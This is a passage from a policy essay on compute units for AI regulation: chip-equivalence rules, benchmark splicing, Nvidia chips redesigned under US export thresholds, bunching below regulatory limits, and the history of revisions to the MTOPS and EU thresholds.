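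A regression is useful for chips that nobody has tested, including those that exist only as designs. It is unnecessary if someone has measured the training speed of both chips being compared.

However, the equation assumes that improving any characteristic always raises speed a little, whereas under the roofline rule only improving the bottleneck does. Suppose the regression gave memory bandwidth a coefficient of 0.2. Cutting an H100's memory bandwidth by 70 percent would then lower its predicted speed by 21 percent. But a program that performs 1,000 operations per byte, as large matrix multiplications can, would run just as fast as before. The formula might work well for existing chips, whose designers try to keep memory and arithmetic in balance, but badly for a chip designed with the formula in mind.

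Such a regression would also have far fewer observations than Byrne and colleagues had. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists specifications for more than 180 AI accelerators, but companies have published comparable training results for only a small share of them. I would use the regression to flag chips for testing, not to decide their legal status.

Software updates keep raising a chip's benchmark results, so comparing a new chip's latest result with an old chip's original one would overstate the new chip's relative performance. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this by continuously rerunning its tests on many types of hardware with current software. A regulator could do the same for training, testing old and new chips in the same month.

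### The H100-equivalent

Units based on a reference chip existed before the H100-equivalent. Amazon used to describe its rented computers in "EC2 compute units", each about as powerful as a server processor from 2007. As Zhu notes, Coyle and Nguyen (2018) divided Amazon's prices by the number of these units because they had too little data for a hedonic regression.

Epoch AI has the most widely used rule for converting AI chips:

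H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that, by this rule, the world's AI chips added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to 8 January 2026. The unit lets Epoch AI add up chips from different makers. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by 65 percent in a quarter, while their total computing power doubled.

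The next table shows how many H100s each chip equals under four possible rules. The second column is Epoch AI's.

| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By speed in shortest floating-point format | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 (integers) | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

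The number of H100s that a Blackwell Ultra chip is worth varies threefold depending on the number format. Packaging has a smaller effect. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the standalone version, the B300, which makes it worth 6.8 H100s instead of 7.6.

The H20 has the widest spread between measures. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million of them in 2024. China therefore received the equivalent of 150,000 H100s by Epoch AI's rule, or 1.2 million by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. An official worried about large training runs should use the lower figure, and one worried about how many AI agents China can run should pay more attention to the higher one.

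Epoch AI has since built a separate index for running models, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that includes memory and communication between chips. Using this index, Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the chips under a cap on 8-bit speed improved like the world's stock, the cap would allow about 1.8 times as much agent work after one year as intended.

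These differences matter most where a limit is low. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 16 H100s. Reaching that limit takes eight B200s, or one ordinary server, by 8-bit speed and four B200s by 4-bit speed. Nvidia's Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s by 8-bit speed and at least 17.7 by 4-bit speed, so a single Rubin chip is over the limit if 4-bit speed is used. The H100 has no 4-bit hardware, so the 4-bit figure for Rubin compares its 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, and a treaty would need to state whether it allows that.

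Once the rule is stated in full, it no longer needs to name a chip. A limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, is the same as a limit of 31,664 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Naming the H100 is still useful because most people will find H100-equivalents easier to picture, and because when a new benchmark comes out, the regulator can run it on an H100 and get a conversion factor the same day.

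Chips that are equivalent in speed also may not be equivalent in other properties, such as power use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion works for H100s, which draw about a kilowatt each. But a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power about 6,000 of them, which match about 15,000 H100s in 8-bit speed. A data centre just too small for satellites to find can therefore hold more computing power with each chip generation, so a treaty that relies on detection should express the size limit in megawatts.

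### Splicing the old unit to the new one

When a regulator replaces a unit, existing limits need a splice. This is a conversion factor measured while both units are in use:

new limit = old limit × (reference machine's score in the new unit ÷ its score in the old unit)

Particle physicists have done this several times. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links about 164 data centres, with 1.3 million processor cores, that analyse data from the experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries pay part of their share of the cost by supplying computing power, so they need a common unit for it. *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting of WLCG computing resources* (Valassi et al., 2020) describes the earlier changes. The physicists went from a "CERN Unit" to a series of industry benchmarks. One of these, SI2K, predicted the speed of real physics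 programs less and less well from about 2005, and the grid replaced it with HEP-SPEC06 in 2009.

HEP-SPEC06 also became outdated. Giordano, Barbet and colleagues (2023), in *HEPScore*, explain that the publisher had stopped supporting the underlying tests and that the performance of newer physics software no longer tracked the scores as closely. They considered SPEC's 2017 suite, but its scores correlated so closely with the old ones that switching would have changed little, and every site would have needed a new licence. They instead built HEPScore23 from seven real programs used by five experiments. It takes about three and a half hours to run, and repeated runs agree to within 1 percent.

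The grid adopted HEPScore23 in April 2023. The benchmark's designers scaled the new score to equal the old one on a single reference server with a 2021 Intel processor, so that sites could carry over their old figures unchanged and wouldn't have to retest their existing machines.

But the ratio between the two scores is below 1 for older servers and rises for newer ones. The table shows what a pledge of 10,000 old units would become under three possible splices.

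| Basis for the conversion | New units per old unit | 10,000 old units become |
|---|---|---|
| The reference server | 1 | 10,000 |
| A line fitted to all the servers tested | 0.953 | 9,530 |
| Processors from 2012 | 0.7 | 7,000 |

A site that pledged 10,000 old units, all from 2012 machines, kept that figure after the change, although the machines delivered only 7,000 new units. It therefore got credit for 43 percent more computing power than it had.

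In *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite*, Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues (2025) checked how well the splice had worked for ATLAS, one of the big LHC experiments. They sent the new benchmark to computing sites as an ordinary job every four hours and compared the results with the performance the sites declared. Of the 72 sites with complete data, 32 percent had at least some machines whose measured performance differed from the declared figure by more than 25 percent.

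The splice caused some of these errors, including an overstatement for a group of 2012 processors. Outdated records seem to have caused more. Administrators had set up 80 percent of the job queues by copying old ones, and half had kept the old performance figure even though many of the machines were new. One group of ARM processors ran almost twice as fast as recorded. Szczepanek and colleagues found that uneven workloads explained only part of the differences.

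Across the whole experiment the errors mostly cancelled out, and the sites together delivered 6 percent more than they had declared. That is accurate enough for physicists planning their total capacity, but not for a regulator, who has to decide about each company separately. The errors in physics were also mostly unintentional, while a company near a legal limit would have good reason to keep an outdated figure that favored it. The checks took only 0.06 percent of the computing time, so a regulator could reasonably require owners of large clusters to run them.

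The same problem would arise if export officials replaced TPP with a measure of training speed. Suppose they scored an A100 as 1. With the rough values for short number formats from the experiments described earlier, an H100 would score about 5.7 and a B200 between 13 and 20. The current chip limit of 4,800 TPP would convert as follows:

| Chip used for the splice | TPP | Training score (A100 = 1) | 4,800 TPP becomes |
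|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 1 | 0.96 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 13 to 20 | 1.7 to 2.7 |

A splice on the A100 would keep that chip just above the limit, where it is now, while a splice on the B200 would put the A100 and every other chip up to about twice the A100's training speed below the limit. The A100 is the natural choice because its score is close to the existing limit, and officials converting MTOPS limits in 2006 also looked for chips near the old limit. But using the A100 would make the limit stricter for newer designs, since a chip with 8-bit hardware could have as little as 2,700 TPP and still reach 0.96. No splice can keep both old and new chips exactly where they were, so officials would have to decide whether they wanted the stricter limit.

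## Chips designed to fall below a threshold

A conversion factor compares existing chips, but once a limit is in force, manufacturers can design new chips to fall below it. Nvidia has done so several times since 2022. Its redesigned chips are useful for judging a unit because they show which specifications a company can easily lower and how much performance customers still get.

### Four Nvidia chips and their limits

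In late August 2022 the US government notified Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia had expected $400 million in quarterly sales there, according to Fortune (2023). A general rule followed in October. As published in the Federal Register, it required a licence only if a chip both scored at least 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic performance, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate counted both directions and all connections except those to memory.

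The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, Nvidia said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach the higher rate. The H800 was a similar modification of the H100, with a transfer rate about half as high, according to a Reuters source cited by Fudzilla.

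The government tightened the rule in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out two more chips for China. The RTX 4090 D is a graphics card for gamers, and the H20 is a data-centre chip. The TPP figures in the table follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Limit | Specification changed | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s transfer rate (October 2022) | Links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s | All of the A100's arithmetic speed (TPP 4,992) |
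| H800 | 600 GB/s transfer rate (October 2022) | Links cut to about half of the H100's 900 GB/s | All of the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speed (TPP 15,830) |
| RTX 4090 D | TPP of 4,800 (October 2023) | TPP cut from about 5,290 to 4,710 | 89% of the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed and all of its memory bandwidth |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 and performance density of 3.2 (October 2023) | TPP cut from 15,830 to 2,368 | 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, 119% of its memory bandwidth and all of its link speed |

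DeepSeek's V3 gives some idea of how much the slower links slow training. Each H800 averaged about 343 trillion operations per second in training, compared with 376 to 425 trillion for each H100 when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic and wrote software to hide communication delays, while its mixture-of-experts design needed more communication than Meta's dense model. Still, a chip allowed under the October 2022 rule could train a leading model at close to the usual speed.

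### Why the interconnect test disappeared

The October 2023 rule dropped the transfer-rate condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The A800 and H800 already exceeded that threshold. Nvidia told US securities regulators that the new rule affected the A800, H800 and RTX 4090, according to The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China*. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) expected the rule to cover Nvidia's L40S and Intel's Gaudi2 as well.

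The Bureau of Industry and Security never directly explained why it dropped the condition. Its closest explanation was that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Elsewhere in the same document, it told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, although the new text for these chips doesn't contain one. That reply may be left over from an earlier draft.

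The old rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the rule by missing either one, and could choose whichever mattered less to customers. Lowering the A100's arithmetic score by 4 percent would also have exempted it. The H100 would have had to lose more than two-thirds of its arithmetic speed, so slowing its links was a much smaller sacrifice.

### How performance density rewards a larger die

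The bureau replaced the interconnect test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. It wanted to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with several smaller ones that together match its performance. Splitting a chip doesn't change its density. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimetres, or 6.04 per square millimetre, and a chip with half the performance on half the silicon would also have 6.04. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, so the half-sized chip would need one too.

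A milder tier covered less dense chips, which exporters could ship to China if they notified the bureau first and it raised no objection within 25 days. The tier started at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and at 1.6 for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400.

Dividing by area has an odd consequence. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,300, and its maker could build it on any of three sizes of die:

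| Die area | Performance density | Treatment under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 350 mm² | 6.6 | Licence |
| 500 mm² | 4.6 | Advance notification |
| 800 mm² | 2.9 | Neither |

All three versions do the same work at the same speed, but the rule treats the largest most leniently because that version uses its silicon least efficiently.

Nvidia's H20, for example, uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres with much of the arithmetic capability disabled, but the disabled silicon still counts as area. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 (2,368 / 814) is 9 percent below the limit of 3.2. If Nvidia had shrunk the die in proportion to the performance, the density would have been about 19, the same as the H100's, and the chip would have needed a licence.

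Rewarding wasted silicon in this way also makes redesign expensive. Matching one H100's arithmetic performance takes nearly seven H20s, and so nearly seven times as much advanced silicon. The A800 and H800 required no such extra silicon. The bureau also counts only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

A fixed density limit becomes stricter over time, however, because each new manufacturing process lets a square millimetre of chip do more arithmetic. Density rose from 6 to 19 between the A100 and the H100. The limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's figure, so chips made with newer processes have to waste more silicon to stay under it.

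### The H20 and the return of bandwidth

In December 2023, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies against redesigning a chip around a "cut line" in a way that still let China do AI. "I'm going to control it the very next day," she said, according to Fortune (2023). Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023) reports that Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines".

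The government took 16 months to control the H20. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China required a licence. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company filing (NVIDIA, 2025). The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's MI308 also needed a licence (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The government had stopped testing interconnect speed in 2023, allowed a chip with full-speed links, and then cited those links as a reason to restrict it.

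The H20 is a weaker example than the H800 of how a unit can be faulty. The H800 kept nearly everything that matters for training, while the H20 lost 85 percent of its arithmetic speed, as the rule intended. By 2025 the government was concerned about running models as well as training them, and the H20's fast memory and links matter more for running them.

Nvidia produced another downgraded chip, the RTX 6000D, after April 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Its memory bandwidth was reportedly 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the limit of 1,400 in the government's notices to chip makers. In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales, Fortune (2025) reports. By December, according to the Institute for Progress, Washington had approved only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had banned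 imports of both the H20 and the RTX 6000D. The January 2026 limits capped TPP and memory bandwidth together.

Officials sometimes set a threshold just above an existing product's score, so a chip that scores just below one wasn't necessarily redesigned to do so. AMD was already selling the MI325X when the bureau set a threshold 0.4 percent above the chip's score.

### Redesign is not false reporting

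The A800 really did have slower links, and the H20 did less arithmetic. Nvidia advertised the lower figures and sold the chips openly. A manufacturer would break the rule if it understated its chip's speed, or if it sold a slowed chip that the buyer could switch back to full speed. An exporter who misdescribed the goods would also break it. In a case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting H100s and H200s, and prosecutors said the shipping papers misclassified them.

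These problems need different responses. Inspectors can catch false figures by testing chips and checking shipments, but testing an A800 would only have confirmed that it was legal. If officials think a lawful product defeats the purpose of a rule, they have to change the rule.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

The best statistical evidence on how manufacturers design products around such thresholds comes from cars. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japan's fuel-economy standards, which set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets fell in steps as weight increased. A car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. A manufacturer could therefore lower a car's target by almost a fifth by adding a few kilograms to one just below the step.

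The data covered every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. Ito and Sallee sorted them by weight into 10-kilogram groups and counted the number in each. They estimated what the distribution would have been without the steps by fitting a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps, then adjusting it to allow for cars that had moved up from lower weights.

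At 1,520 kilograms there were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kilograms there were 8.5 times as many. The rule made about 10 percent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars do more harm to other people in a crash, and Ito and Sallee estimate that the additional road deaths cost around $1 billion a year. That figure is rough, but the evidence that manufacturers responded to the rule is very strong. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights.

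Performance density works much like the Japanese standards. A heavier car is allowed to use more fuel, and a chip with a larger die is allowed to do more arithmetic. In both cases the regulator cares about one attribute but lets a second one change the limit, so manufacturers have a reason to increase the second. When a rule sets a sharp threshold on an attribute that is cheap to change, manufacturers tend to design products that fall just on the lenient side.

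Only some firms change their size to avoid regulation. Ito and Sallee cite research showing that American livestock farms stay small to avoid stricter federal rules. They also cite a study of air-pollution law that found no evidence of firms manipulating their size to qualify for an exemption, although firms did move to less regulated counties. They predict the largest distortions where the attribute a rule is based on responds most to incentives.

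There are far too few AI chips for a similar statistical test, so the case that Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits depends on timing, specifications and the company's own statements. For the A800 and H20, that evidence is hardly disputed. Fortune (2025), for instance, reports that Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's rules.

### Whether training runs cluster below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

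A developer planning a training run slightly above 10²⁵ operations has an incentive to trim it, because the EU AI Act imposes additional duties above that threshold. Under the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, using 5 percent less computation raises a model's loss by only about 0.3 percent. Cutting a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations to below 10²⁵ would raise the loss by nearly 6 percent, which a company competing for the lead would probably not accept. Any cluster of runs just below the threshold should therefore consist mainly of runs that would otherwise have ended just above it.

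The public figures don't show such a cluster. The developers of three well-known Chinese models have published enough details to apply the rule of six:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

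All three models are below the 10²⁵ threshold, but their developers could have at least doubled the computation without crossing it. A company aiming to stay just under the limit would have come closer to it, as Nvidia did with the H20. Scarce chips, limited budgets and similar designs are more likely explanations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above the threshold.

Three or four models are too few to show whether developers are stopping just below the threshold, and most leading developers don't publish their totals. Outside estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a narrow cluster. Suppose ten developers each stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. If outsiders' estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, they would range from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, and many would be above the threshold. Ito and Sallee could see clusters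 in car weights because they had each car's weight to the nearest 10 kilograms.

Even a clear cluster could have an innocent cause. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a month could end up near 10²⁵ operations without thinking about the law. Totals reported to a regulator could also cluster because developers choose between two estimation methods that often give different results, even if the law doesn't affect the runs themselves.

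The Japanese study suggests a better test, whether the bunching of training runs just below a threshold moves when the threshold does. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, runs that had stopped just short of 10²⁵ for legal reasons should become larger. Bunching caused by budgets or the size of computing clusters should stay where it is. The test would need accurate compute totals from before and after the change, so regulators would have to start collecting them before they moved the threshold.

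### Remedies and their costs

Adding parameters makes a rule harder to design around only if each one can trigger the rule by itself, which neither of the two in the October 2022 rule could do. The designer then has to keep every specification below its limit, which makes the chip less useful to customers than staying below just one would.

Such a rule also covers chips that nobody is worried about. The October 2023 rule therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if companies didn't design or market them for data centres. The RTX 4090 D depends on that exemption, because its density is about 7.7 and it would need a licence if Nvidia sold it as a data-centre chip. The exemption spares gamers and card makers a lot of paperwork, but it makes a chip's legal status depend partly on its marketing, which is even easier to change than its links to other chips.

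More parameters also mean more work for exporters. One commenter told the bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand the October 2022 rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or hold back lawful exports to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

Graduated duties reduce what a company gains by staying just below any one threshold, but Japan's experience with fuel-economy standards suggests that they don't remove the incentive. The 2009 standards replaced seven weight steps for ordinary cars with twelve smaller ones. Models still clustered at the steps, at 1.6 to 4.1 times the expected number, compared with 2.1 to 8.5 times before. A standard that varied smoothly with weight would have no steps to cluster at, but manufacturers would still gain something from every additional kilogram.

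Adding a milder tier for chips can lead designers to aim below that tier instead. Nvidia went below the notification tier as well as the level that required a licence. The case for graduated duties is stronger for training runs, because a developer has little reason to shrink a model to avoid sending a short notice. However, the regulator must then process many notices about harmless models.

Another approach is to limit a property that manufacturers can't lower much without losing the capability the government wants to withhold. Arithmetic speed is a good choice for training because lowering it much makes a chip worse at training. A redesign that gives up the withheld capability serves the rule's purpose, but that purpose can change, as it did with the H20. Measured training speed would be tied even more closely to the capability itself, but a company could keep its score low by tuning the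 test badly.

Officials can also judge chips by what buyers could do with them. The October 2022 rule let the bureau notify individual companies that they need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer. The notice can be oral, as long as the bureau confirms it in writing within two working days. Notifying a company is much faster than rewriting a rule, and designers can't build a chip to fall just below a threshold that hasn't been published.

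Companies also can't plan around limits set by individual notices. NVIDIA (2025) reported that the notice about the H20 led to a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip. The government began to reconsider the notice within four months. Such notices are therefore most useful as a stopgap for a chip that clearly defeats the purpose of a rule, such as the H800, while officials work out a limit that applies to everyone.

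## Revising the unit and the threshold

When officials revise a compute limit, they may be correcting the unit, moving the threshold or changing the rule's purpose. Stating whether Rubin's speed on compressed data counts towards total processing performance (TPP) would correct the unit. Raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would move the threshold. The US government changed the purpose of its chip controls when it restricted the H20, because by then it was worried about running models as well as training them. Any of these changes can be published as a new number in a technical notice, which makes it hard to tell a correction to the unit from a decision to allow more exports.

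Different bodies should correct the unit, move the threshold and set the rule's purpose. A technical agency should correct the unit, because the work requires engineers and may have to happen within months. Moving the threshold trades safety against cost, so a minister or regulator who answers to the legislature and publishes reasons should decide it. The legislature itself should set the purpose, or the member states if the rule is a treaty.

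An agency can show that a correction to the unit leaves the threshold unchanged by scoring existing machines under the old and new rules. Some machines will move from one side of the threshold to the other, because no conversion factor suits every design. If nearly all of those move in the same direction, the correction has effectively raised or lowered the threshold, and whoever is responsible for the threshold should have to approve the change.

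### From 1,500 to 190,000 MTOPS

The best-documented case of a compute threshold being revised is the US export limit in MTOPS, a unit that measured real performance poorly. The table shows the score above which exporting a computer to countries such as China and Russia required a licence. The 1994 figure was the general definition of a supercomputer.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers | Limit for military buyers | Civilian limit compared with the previous one |
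|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | – |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of these steps, and *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of an official report, confirms the figures for 2000. The civilian limit rose 127-fold in eight years, to nearly a thousand times the 1992 definition of 195 MTOPS.

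A defence law passed in November 1997 required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the limit. The report had to cover the availability abroad of computers between the old and new limits, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security.

GAO, Congress's auditor, found the government's February and August 2000 reports inadequate. Both relied on manufacturers' forecasts of the processors that would be in mass production within six months. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but the industry expected eight-processor computers scoring 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. The August report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications up to that limit. It didn't assess what any of them would mean for US security or mention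 that clusters had already passed the new limit.

The next justification GAO examined relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In December 2001 the president's report listed ten companies as due to make servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors by early 2002, with each server scoring close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials hadn't formally studied foreign availability, because the industry had made its case informally. Demand was also low. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

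The threshold rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS mainly because officials changed their reference computer from one with eight processors to one with 32. Faster chips explain very little of the rise. In August 2000 the government already expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn, and the Itanium scored about 6,500. Choosing a larger reference computer was a decision about how large a machine China could buy without a licence, and Congress would have found it easier to debate in those terms.

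Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had based the 2002 figure on the market and on what it thought it could control. Availability is a fair reason to raise a limit, since a licence requirement for something buyers can get elsewhere mainly costs American companies sales. But availability is evidence of what a government can enforce and doesn't show which computers are dangerous. A 2001 report by the US nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers, and a new Intel chip didn't raise that figure.

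The State Department replied that clusters had made the limit unenforceable anyway. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster didn't match a single high-performance computer. If that was right, the higher limit let buyers purchase machines they would have struggled to build. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the law never defined "widely available" or "controllable", so neither department had a standard to meet.

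The government also found it easier to raise the limit than to replace the unit it was measured in. In July 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require changing the law, because Congress had written the reporting duty in terms of MTOPS. Officials therefore kept raising a limit measured in a unit they considered outdated. A better law would state the purpose and the reporting duty, and leave the formula to regulations.

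The increase to 190,000 also put the United States out of step with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. Their limit was still 28,000. They agreed to the higher figure in December 2002, and *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that the United States then raised its general control level to match. When one member can move first and the rest follow, the most permissive country in effect sets the threshold for all of them.

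### A new unit and a looser limit on the same day

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT) and set the new main limit at 0.75 WT. Officials converted some minor limits by calculating the WT score of a chip near the old limit, but they chose the main limit without converting the old one.

Converting the main limit in the same way would have given a very different figure. The first Itanium performed up to 3.2 billion 64-bit operations per second, so a server with 32 of them, the machine used to justify the 190,000 MTOPS limit, rated 0.3 × 32 × 0.0032, or about 0.031 WT. By that measure, the new limit was 24 times as high as the old one. The exact ratio depends on the reference machine, but the gap is too large for any reasonable choice to eliminate.

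GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) includes a rough version of the re-scoring test. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export to countries of concern, with extensive conditions. Under the new limit of 0.75 WT, 28 of them wouldn't have needed a licence. Commerce answered that it had since approved two more computers above the new limit and expected more applications as technology advanced. The Defense Department added that small mass-produced servers would soon have exceeded the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS, and that many of the 29 machines were becoming obsolete.

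These may have been good reasons for a looser limit, but they were unrelated to the faults of MTOPS. GAO couldn't establish why the agencies had picked 0.75 WT over the other values they considered, because the agencies hadn't recorded how they reached the decision. Officials could have published both 0.031 WT as the conversion of the old limit and 0.75 WT as the new limit, which would have shown Congress how large an increase it was being asked to accept.

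The Bureau of Industry and Security also found an outdated provision that exempted controlled computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a special review. The exemption stopped covering anything in 1998, when the level at which controls began rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS, but officials overlooked it through several more updates. A law should state its limit once and have every other provision refer to it.

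### Amendment by officials and scheduled review

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. Developers always know the current number, and officials can weigh considerations that a formula would leave out.

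The drawback is that the Commission has no deadline to act. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ in 2025, but according to Ansari the threshold was still 10²⁵ in April 2026. The wording also doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, since it mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess every year whether the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, still fit the technology, and to recommend any changes. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the threshold itself, so elected politicians keep control of it, but they may take years to act on a good recommendation.

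That is a long delay when frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds twice a year and setting each one high enough to allow for a doubling of training compute before the next review.

Frequent reviews create problems for developers because the threshold could change during a training run, which typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues propose publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds so that companies can plan. They also warn that developers may time their projects or disclosures to influence an expected review. They lean towards a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously, because it would build up technical expertise and respond faster to a breakthrough. But companies would have less warning of a change, and could still time their disclosures to influence the body's decisions.

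For rules about model capability, the best of these arrangements is a scheduled review combined with a power to amend the threshold. The regulator should have to publish a decision at every review, even if it leaves the threshold unchanged. Otherwise nobody can tell whether officials still think the threshold is right or have stopped checking it.

### Indexing to sales

An index changes the limit automatically. In 2000 GAO described a proposal from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, to tie the computer limit to mass-market processors. Every six months, or when the industry asked, the commerce secretary would determine which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. A computer would need a licence if it exceeded a set multiple of one such processor's performance. To prove that a product was commercial, its maker might first have to sell 100 or 500 units in the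 United States.

Such an index relies on completed sales, so the Itanium forecast couldn't have changed it. In August 2000 the limit of 28,000 MTOPS was between seven and nine times the score of the fastest mass-market processor. If officials had kept the same multiple, and the Itanium had sold well enough to qualify, the limit in 2002 would have been between about 46,000 and 61,000 MTOPS. The actual limit was at least three times as high. Under a fixed multiple, officials would have had to argue openly for the larger machines they wanted to release.

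Experts GAO consulted doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and some manufacturers doubted that the government could keep up with the market. A government official objected, more seriously, that the index had no connection to national security. Under the index, the government would clear a processor for export because Americans were buying it, regardless of what a foreign weapons laboratory could do with it.

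### Indexing to a rank

GAO also described a proposal to require licences for any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The threshold could instead be set at 250th or 100th place. Supporters liked that anyone could check the benchmark and that one or two new chips wouldn't suddenly shift the threshold.

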